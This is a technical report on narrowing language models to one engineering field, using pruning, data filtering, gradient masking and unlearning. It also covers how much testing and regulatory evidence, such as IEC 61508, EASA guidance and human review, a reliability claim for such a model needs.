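L + λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

where L is the loss, g is the group of weights θ_i attached to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root measures the overall size of a neuron's weights. The penalty pulls a neuron towards zero with the same force however small its weights become, so neurons that contribute little to the wanted task tend to vanish altogether. After this step, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network more heavily, and they could not restore the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

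### Making a small model from a large one

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The narrow task was to recognise the even digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and an accuracy of 98.7%, and each small network had to reach 97%. Pruning the general network reached that accuracy with fewer neurons and training examples than either alternative. Only pruned networks could consistently reach it with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

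In the second test, Michaud and colleagues specialised Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion weights, in Python code. They deleted between 50% and 95% of its neurons, along with many of the channels that carry information between layers, and trained the remainder on Python. For comparison, they trained some new networks on Python alone and others to imitate a larger Llama model. For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted code substantially better than the comparison networks. They call this finding tentative, and they did not adjust the training settings to each model's size.

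The comparison also leaves out the training that went into the original Llama. The pruned models benefited from all the text on which Meta had already trained it, while the networks trained from scratch had only Python. That advantage is a good reason to start from an existing general model, but it doesn't show that narrow training is itself inefficient.

Choosing carefully which neurons to remove made little difference once the model was trained further. After careful pruning removed half of one model's neurons and a fifth of its channels, further training brought its loss on Python back to the original level of about 1.30. A model with the same share removed at random reached 1.301 in the same time. Pruning had therefore not found a distinct set of "Python neurons", and most of the recovery came from the further training.

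Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their MNIST and language models outside the narrow tasks, so the pruned Llama may have lost its knowledge of chemistry or kept much of it. The results show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small model that is good at Python, but not that the model is narrow.

A study of translation gives some reason to doubt that pruning a model for one task removes all its other abilities. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) pruned general models built from many sub-networks, called experts, using translations from English into other languages. The pruned model could still translate into languages not used in the pruning, and it remained strong at translating back into English. This would suit a translation service but not a developer who wanted a model that could analyse beams but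 couldn't attempt plates, because the abilities most likely to survive are those closest to the model's specialty.

Michaud and colleagues end with a more basic uncertainty about how general models work. If a general model consists of many separate mechanisms for separate tasks, a developer should be able to extract the ones for a single field. But if its performance depends on one general method of reasoning, it may be very difficult to make a narrow model that is equally strong.

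### Leaving material out of training

Filtering the training data can stop an ability from forming. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter rejected any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training. In the final stage, adding a small classifier that could readmit harmless documents cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

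The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed biology. On tests that presented each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning.

Removing whole documents also discards the useful text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine but keep biology. An unfiltered model needed only about a seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. It needed about a thirtieth to match a model trained on data with whole documents removed. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other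 subjects.

Filters have to be thorough because a model can learn a skill from a little leftover text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early general model that learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A model might similarly learn about plates from a few remarks in a beam textbook.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training text, but not on general tendencies such as writing abusively. If so, filtering would help with only part of the problem in engineering. It could keep a model from learning the formula for a plate's deflection, but not from learning to answer every question, including those outside the field, because almost any collection of questions and answers could teach that.

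Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about the removed biology when given a passage containing the answer. A beam model with retrieval could have the same problem, because one bad search could put a page about plates in its prompt.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering needs accurate labels, and each combination of abilities requires a separate training run. Another approach is to train on everything but make the unwanted subject change only a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia:

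1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons.
2. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights changed.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles could change any weight.
4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

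At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data. The method also made general training less efficient, by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the computing power (the paper gives both figures).

Even with ordinary filtering, a developer can't expect to remove one subject without hurting performance on related ones. A model trained on all but the biology articles also did worse on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than one trained on everything.

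Masking tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, but deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% as many. The unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, because these had already begun to specialise in the language.

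*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch each module on or off, so one training run replaces five runs on filtered data. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results closely matched those of filtering.

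A small experiment in the same study illustrates how little removal does when subjects overlap. Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories, with removable modules for four topics. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. For a model trained without any of those stories, the figure was 65%. A model can learn most of what it needs for deadline stories from other stories, just as it can learn most of what it needs for plate problems from beam problems.

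All of these models required a new pretraining run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to apply masking to an existing mixture-of-experts model by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. Developers who can't afford to pretrain a model would then be able to use the approach.

### Unlearning and then distilling

Unlearning takes less compute because it only adjusts a finished model. But the abilities it suppresses often return after a little further training, sometimes even when that training is on another subject. An operator who had a model unlearn plates and then fine-tuned it on company documents might accidentally undo the removal.

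Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made the removal last longer by training a new network with random starting weights to imitate the model after unlearning. The new network learned the abilities the model still displayed, without inheriting the weights that held the suppressed ones.

Because this costs nearly as much as training a model again, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the adjusted model:

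θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ_unlearned stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of those weights the noise replaces. If α is 0, the weights don't change, and if α and β are both 1, the copy starts from random weights. Higher values of α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage.

Distillation also passes on any harm the unlearning did. In a test that removed multiplication and division, one unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the removal was less durable in a model distilled from this second one than in a model distilled from the first.

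| Study and method | Ability removed | Cost | Durability under further training on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered documents | Biology related to weapons | No loss observed in unrelated abilities | Resisted up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best methods applied after training |
| Rathi and Radford, filtered tokens | Medicine | No noticeable loss in other subjects | Ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method |
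| Shilov and colleagues, masked updates | Biology | 5–6% of computing power | Recovered after 350 steps, against 50 for unlearning and 325–350 for filtering |
| Lee and colleagues, unlearning and distillation | Korean, or multiplication and division | 60–80% of the computing power of retraining | Similar to filtering at the strongest setting |

The step counts can't be compared between rows because the models and subjects differ. Within each study, though, the effects of leaving material out or confining it lasted much longer than those of unlearning alone.

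The table may understate the drawbacks for larger models. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to Gemma-2-2B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88%. They attribute the drop to too little training in the distillation step, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. Shilov and colleagues also caution that their models were small and that they measured only loss, which may not reflect how well a model does real tasks.

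### Why failing a test does not show that an ability is absent

Lee and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two models of the same size, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs matched almost perfectly, so a test of Korean would have given nearly the same result for both. But when both models received further training in Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network trained to imitate the English-only model did not have this advantage.

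The two models behaved alike, but the formerly bilingual one still had much of its Korean in its weights.

Test scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46% on a standard test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for guessing. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false statements about the removed biology, and the models' scores often rose. They suspect that this training made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. To reduce the problem, they dropped questions that three other models had answered correctly when shown only the answer options.

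Trying to restore a removed ability is a stronger test of the removal than asking the model ordinary questions. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a failed attempt gives only a lower limit on what the model might do, since another method could succeed.

### One hazardous topic and everything outside beam theory

Removing a hazardous topic is easier partly because a developer can collect examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology and checked the result with an existing set of questions. The wider project behind those materials reportedly cost over $200,000. They still did not settle exactly which answers are acceptable.

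No comparable collection could cover everything outside beam theory. A developer would need to list the permitted material instead of the forbidden topics, and a tester would need questions on every other subject, including those nobody had thought to list. If only beam problems were permitted, the developer would in effect be training a model from scratch.

To be useful, a language model specialised in beam theory also needs ordinary language, algebra and unit conversion. With those skills, it can attempt a plate problem by treating the plate as a strip that bends like a beam. Plate theory extends beam theory to two directions, so the two probably overlap even more than biology and chemistry do.

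Removing a few specific related topics, such as plates, shells and nonlinear materials, would be more practical. A developer could put each topic in its own module and measure how accuracy on beams changes when the modules are switched off. None of these studies tested this on a branch of mechanics.

Successful removal could make the model more dangerous. Without plate theory, a model may be less likely to identify a question as being about a plate, and more likely to apply the beam formula and get a badly wrong deflection, as with the square plate in the earlier example.

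There is some evidence that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford report that models whose training data had been filtered to remove medical knowledge could learn to refuse medical questions, and that this training carried over to new questions better than it did in an unfiltered model. Without refusal training, the filtered models still answered medical questions, but were correct only about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. The same training might work less well for a beam model, because plate questions are harder to recognise by their vocabulary than medical questions.

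### Starting with nothing to remove

A model trained from scratch on beam problems has almost no other abilities to remove. A generator that writes only about shafts, like Factorium, doesn't add stray sentences on other subjects, and this is better evidence that the model lacks other abilities than any test of the finished model. Further training could still teach the model about plates, but it would have to learn about them from the beginning.

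Such a model loses the language and reasoning that help with real requests, which are often less complete than Factorium's templates. General text contains many examples of people being vague and correcting one another. The model may also have too little language to explain that a dimension is missing, even if its developers want it to refuse incomplete requests.

A developer could compromise by pretraining a model on general text, filtered to remove the branches of mechanics that the model should not attempt. The model would learn ordinary language and mathematics from the rest. But O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 900 times as much text as Mini-Enedina's training set, and their models were still weaker than others of similar size. Few engineering firms could pay for training on that scale, so most would have to rely on a large developer to decide what to leave out.

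## How much testing a reliability claim needs, and what regulators ask

An operator needs to know how often a model will be wrong, however the developer narrowed it. Even a perfect test score leaves some doubt about the failure rate, and showing by testing alone that the rate is very low can take tens of thousands of trials. Adding an independent check on the model's answers is often easier. Aviation regulators are willing to give credit for such a check, but an engineer who reads the model's answer first may not be independent.

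### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester gives it n requests whose results don't depend on one another. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the tester looks for the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

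p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a one in 20 chance of passing every test.

With no failures in 6,000 tests, the number run on Mini-Enedina, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. With none in 2,000 tests, the number run on the reactor control model, it is 0.15%. Each bound applies only to the kind of failure tested for. Mini-Enedina's clearest perfect score was for output format, so the 0.05% bound applies to badly formatted responses, not wrong deflections. The reactor control model made no errors above 10%, but it missed the 5% band 53 times, and the upper bound on its rate of those misses is about 3.3%.

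One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer corrects the fault and reruns the same tests without a failure, they still can't claim 3/n, because the model has been adjusted to those tests.

### How low a failure rate has to be

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the average chance of a dangerous failure when the function is needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper limit for rare demands:

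| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

A bound of 0.05% falls in the band for level 3 and one of 0.15% in the band for level 2, but the comparison is too favourable to both models. A design aid isn't a safety function in the standard's sense, and a model that controlled a reactor's power would have to meet the hourly limits. If it gave one command an hour and 0.15% of its commands failed dangerously, it would exceed the upper limit for level 1 by a factor of 150. Demonstrating even level 1 would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. Test results alone also aren't enough to meet a level. For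 software, the standard relies heavily on prescribed methods of development and verification, because programming faults don't occur at random as failures of worn-out relays do.

The hourly and per-demand limits apply only to dangerous failures. For a design aid, the equivalent would be a wrong answer that somebody might use, so a refusal wouldn't count and obvious gibberish might not either.

An independent check can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to fewer than 1 in 100 requests, and a checker misses fewer than 1 in 100 wrong answers. If they fail independently, fewer than 1 request in 10,000 ends in an undetected error. Demonstrating each rate takes about 300 failure-free tests, or 600 in all, while testing the combined system directly would take about 30,000. But this works only if the failures are independent. If the model and the checker both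 use the length of a beam where they should use the distance between its supports, the checker will approve the model's mistakes.

### Tests drawn from real use

The bound holds only for requests like those in the test, so the tester should draw the test requests at random from real use. None of the main cases meets this condition. Mini-Enedina's questions came from the program that wrote its training data, and the reactor control model's main test always started from the same normal state. The examination model answered exam papers from 2015 to 2021, which were written for trainees and gave four options for each question, unlike the problems an operator faces at work.

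The real failure rate can then be much higher than the bound. Suppose 1% of an office's requests involve a support arrangement that the test generator never produces, and the model gets all of them wrong. Its failure rate is at least 1%, twenty times the 0.05% bound calculated from 6,000 correct answers. If the model also answered 60,000 questions from the same generator correctly, the bound would fall to 0.005%, but the real failure rate would stay the same.

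Real requests also leave out necessary details. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked a laboratory assistant based on GPT-4o for the stiffness of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy used in reactors. They worded the question in three ways and got 211, 207 and 208 GPa. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but the reported value at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C) is 125.5 GPa. None of the answers mentioned that the temperature was missing, although the assistant named temperature as the most important factor when asked directly. Repeating a question can therefore expose inconsistency, but it doesn't reveal an assumption that all the answers share.

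Representative testing is more feasible in a narrow field than for a general chatbot, because nobody could list and sample everything people ask a chatbot. An office that analyses only shafts can list the ways its requests vary, record several thousand of them and have a solver score most of the answers. At 20 requests per working day, collecting 3,000 would take 150 working days.

But the narrow use makes this possible, not the narrow training. A general model that the office used only for shafts would be just as easy to test, and a narrowly trained model would still lack representative tests if there were no record of real requests.

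### Europe's proposals for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) proposed rules for AI would link testing to conditions of use. An applicant would have to define an operational domain for the complete system and a more detailed operational design domain for the AI component, which states in writing the conditions under which the component may be used. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency treats these domains as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can trace each part of conventional software to a written requirement, but they can't trace a neural network's weights this way. Instead, they show that the network produced an output under conditions for which they have evidence.

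An invented domain for a shaft model might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Solid round steel bar | Plate, tube or curved bar |
| Supports | One at each end, free to turn | Clamped end, or supports moved inwards |
| Span divided by diameter | 3 to 20 | Any other ratio |
| Stress | Below the yield stress | Permanent deformation |
| Request | All dimensions given, in millimetres | Missing dimension or other units |

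This is much more precise than "beam problems" and would, for example, exclude BeamPERL's moved supports. A similar table for the main reactor control model would have exposed its biggest weakness, because the domain would contain only one starting state.

Enforcing the table still requires extracting the values correctly from the user's text, and a developer has to know which conditions matter. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining these domains. It proposes a standard table format and a process for defining them.

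*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, lists the evidence the agency expects. A developer must show that the system works safely and reliably within its declared domain, through testing that includes robustness to changed conditions. The data must be representative, and regulators should ask whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones. After deployment, the operator must watch for declining performance, misuse, unexpected behaviour and drift (a gradual change in the data the system receives). For the shaft model, an operator could track the share of requests outside the domain and the number of answers that disagree with the solver.

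The latest draft also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers data from real conditions. An operator can collect representative tests by running the system on real requests while people continue to rely on the existing method instead of the model's answers.

EASA bases the evidence a software tool needs on how much people rely on its output. A tool may not need formal approval (qualification) if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If an organisation relies on the output without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, if a separate solver checks every answer from a shaft model, the model might need little evidence of its own, however narrow or general it is.

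### Whether these texts cover language models

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal applies to AI that learns from data, and Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) describes it as covering supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. It is debatable whether a language model fits that description, because developers usually call next-token prediction self-supervised learning.

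EASA's draft guidance, released for comment in June 2026, is clearer but not binding. It extends earlier guidance to more AI techniques and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft explicitly includes large language models and allows cautious use of off-the-shelf ones where a failure would not be too serious.

The draft covers only "artificial narrow intelligence", which it uses to mean systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Even a general model could qualify if its developer confined it to one job. EASA excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that can do anything.

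Related standards are also unfinished. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as due for publication at the end of 2026. It also lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

The 2024 joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators sets out two criteria, the significance of a failure and the system's autonomy. Neither depends on the type of AI, so both apply to a language model as they do to any other system with the same job. By these criteria, the reactor control model would need closer scrutiny if it moved the rods itself than if it only suggested commands.

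### When an engineer starts from the AI's draft

Both sets of regulators are wary of relying on a human reviewer, and EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) explains mathematically why a review can fail in hazard analysis, where engineers list what could go wrong with a system. The analysis assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%.

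In the arrangement that Siddique considers most dangerous, the AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it. Four effects then reduce the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed:

- *Framing.* The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of, leaving 80% of the possibilities open.
- *Attention.* Checking the draft takes 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for independent searching.
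- *Confidence.* The engineer doubts findings that the AI didn't make, and keeps only 70% of them.
- *Time.* Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and allow only 60% of the usual time.

Siddique multiplies these figures (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) to get about 0.10, so the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed falls from 85% to about 8.6%. The draft misses 35% of hazards, so the engineer's review adds three percentage points. Together, the AI and the engineer find 68% of hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone.

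| Way of working | Analysts | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 1 | 68% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 3 | 88% |
| AI only formats documents and checks them against standards | 1 | 84% |
| Engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

Siddique states that the four reductions are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the results depend on assumptions. Some also depend on uneven comparisons, since the 88% for separate work is based on three engineers and the 68% for review on one. With one engineer in both arrangements, Siddique's formulas give 84% for separate work and 68% for review. Separate work is still much better than review, but it no longer beats the engineer alone. With three engineers, almost all of the benefit comes from the people, since setting the AI's contribution to zero changes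 the result by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The 90% figure also depends on the assumption that the engineer has the full time for the first draft, although Siddique says time pressure applies there too. If the engineer's ability fell by 15%, the reduction used for separate work, the result would be 81%.

In Siddique's mathematical model, the outcome depends partly on how capable the AI is, contrary to Siddique's conclusion that only how people use it matters. An engineer reviewing the AI's draft does as well as one working alone once the AI finds enough hazards by itself. Siddique puts that threshold at 74%, but the formula gives about 84%, which is almost as high as the engineer's own success rate.

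A check is more useful when it is independent of the model's answer. An engineer who estimates a shaft's deflection before seeing the answer can notice a tenfold error, but may spend the time confirming that the code runs if they read the answer first.

### Which evaluations need people

Only people who know the work can spot some failures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for deciding when to use human evaluators and when automatic tests are enough. It divides a model's life into data preparation, development, deployment and monitoring. At each stage, a developer can ask whether the system was built correctly, whether it does its job and how it compares with alternatives. Each question has an automatic and a human version.

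Boring and colleagues list nine situations that require human involvement. These include judging correctness where no objective measure exists, certifying outputs for safety-critical use, tracing faults that appear only in certain contexts, and checking that a model is suitable before reusing it for another purpose. By these criteria, a solver could score Mini-Enedina's deflections automatically, but an engineer would have to judge whether the model's program described the shaft the user intended.

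The framework allows less evaluation for a small model whose use is narrow and unrelated to safety. Narrowness alone doesn't earn that allowance.

Idaho National Laboratory has adapted a small model called MIRACLE to find and summarise nuclear regulatory documents. Researchers compared two versions of it. In one, fine-tuning replaced general knowledge with nuclear knowledge, while the other used LoRA to add nuclear knowledge and keep the rest. Boring and colleagues report that automatic scores and human judgements did not always agree, but they give no figures and do not say which version users preferred. A developer who chose between such versions by automatic score alone could therefore pick the one that is less useful to engineers.

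### Whether a narrow tool makes people rely on it too much

A narrow tool, such as a shaft calculator, could make overreliance less likely because its purpose is obvious, its users are likely to know the subject, and its limits are easier to learn than those of a general-purpose chatbot. A written operational design domain would make those limits even clearer.

It could also have the opposite effect, because a label such as "beam specialist" encourages users to trust the tool, and a long run of correct answers gives them little reason to check the next one. Siddique's framing effect might also be stronger, since a tool that covers only shafts will never flag a failing bearing.

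A more accurate model can let through just as many errors if engineers trust it more and so catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a general model is wrong 2% of the time and engineers catch 80% of its mistakes, so that undetected errors make up 0.4% of its answers. If a narrow model is wrong only 0.5% of the time but engineers catch just 10% of its mistakes, undetected errors make up 0.45% of its answers.

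Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This result is relevant to near-domain queries, but the experiment did not compare a narrow tool with a general one. Apparently no published study has made that comparison for engineers.

*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes a method that could be adapted for this. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers of either kind. A tester could give engineers the same mix of correct and incorrect shaft calculations, tell half of them that the answers came from a beam specialist and the other half that they came from a general chatbot, and record which answers they accept. Adding plate problems solved as if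 they were beams would show whether the label makes engineers less likely to notice that a question is outside the tool's domain.
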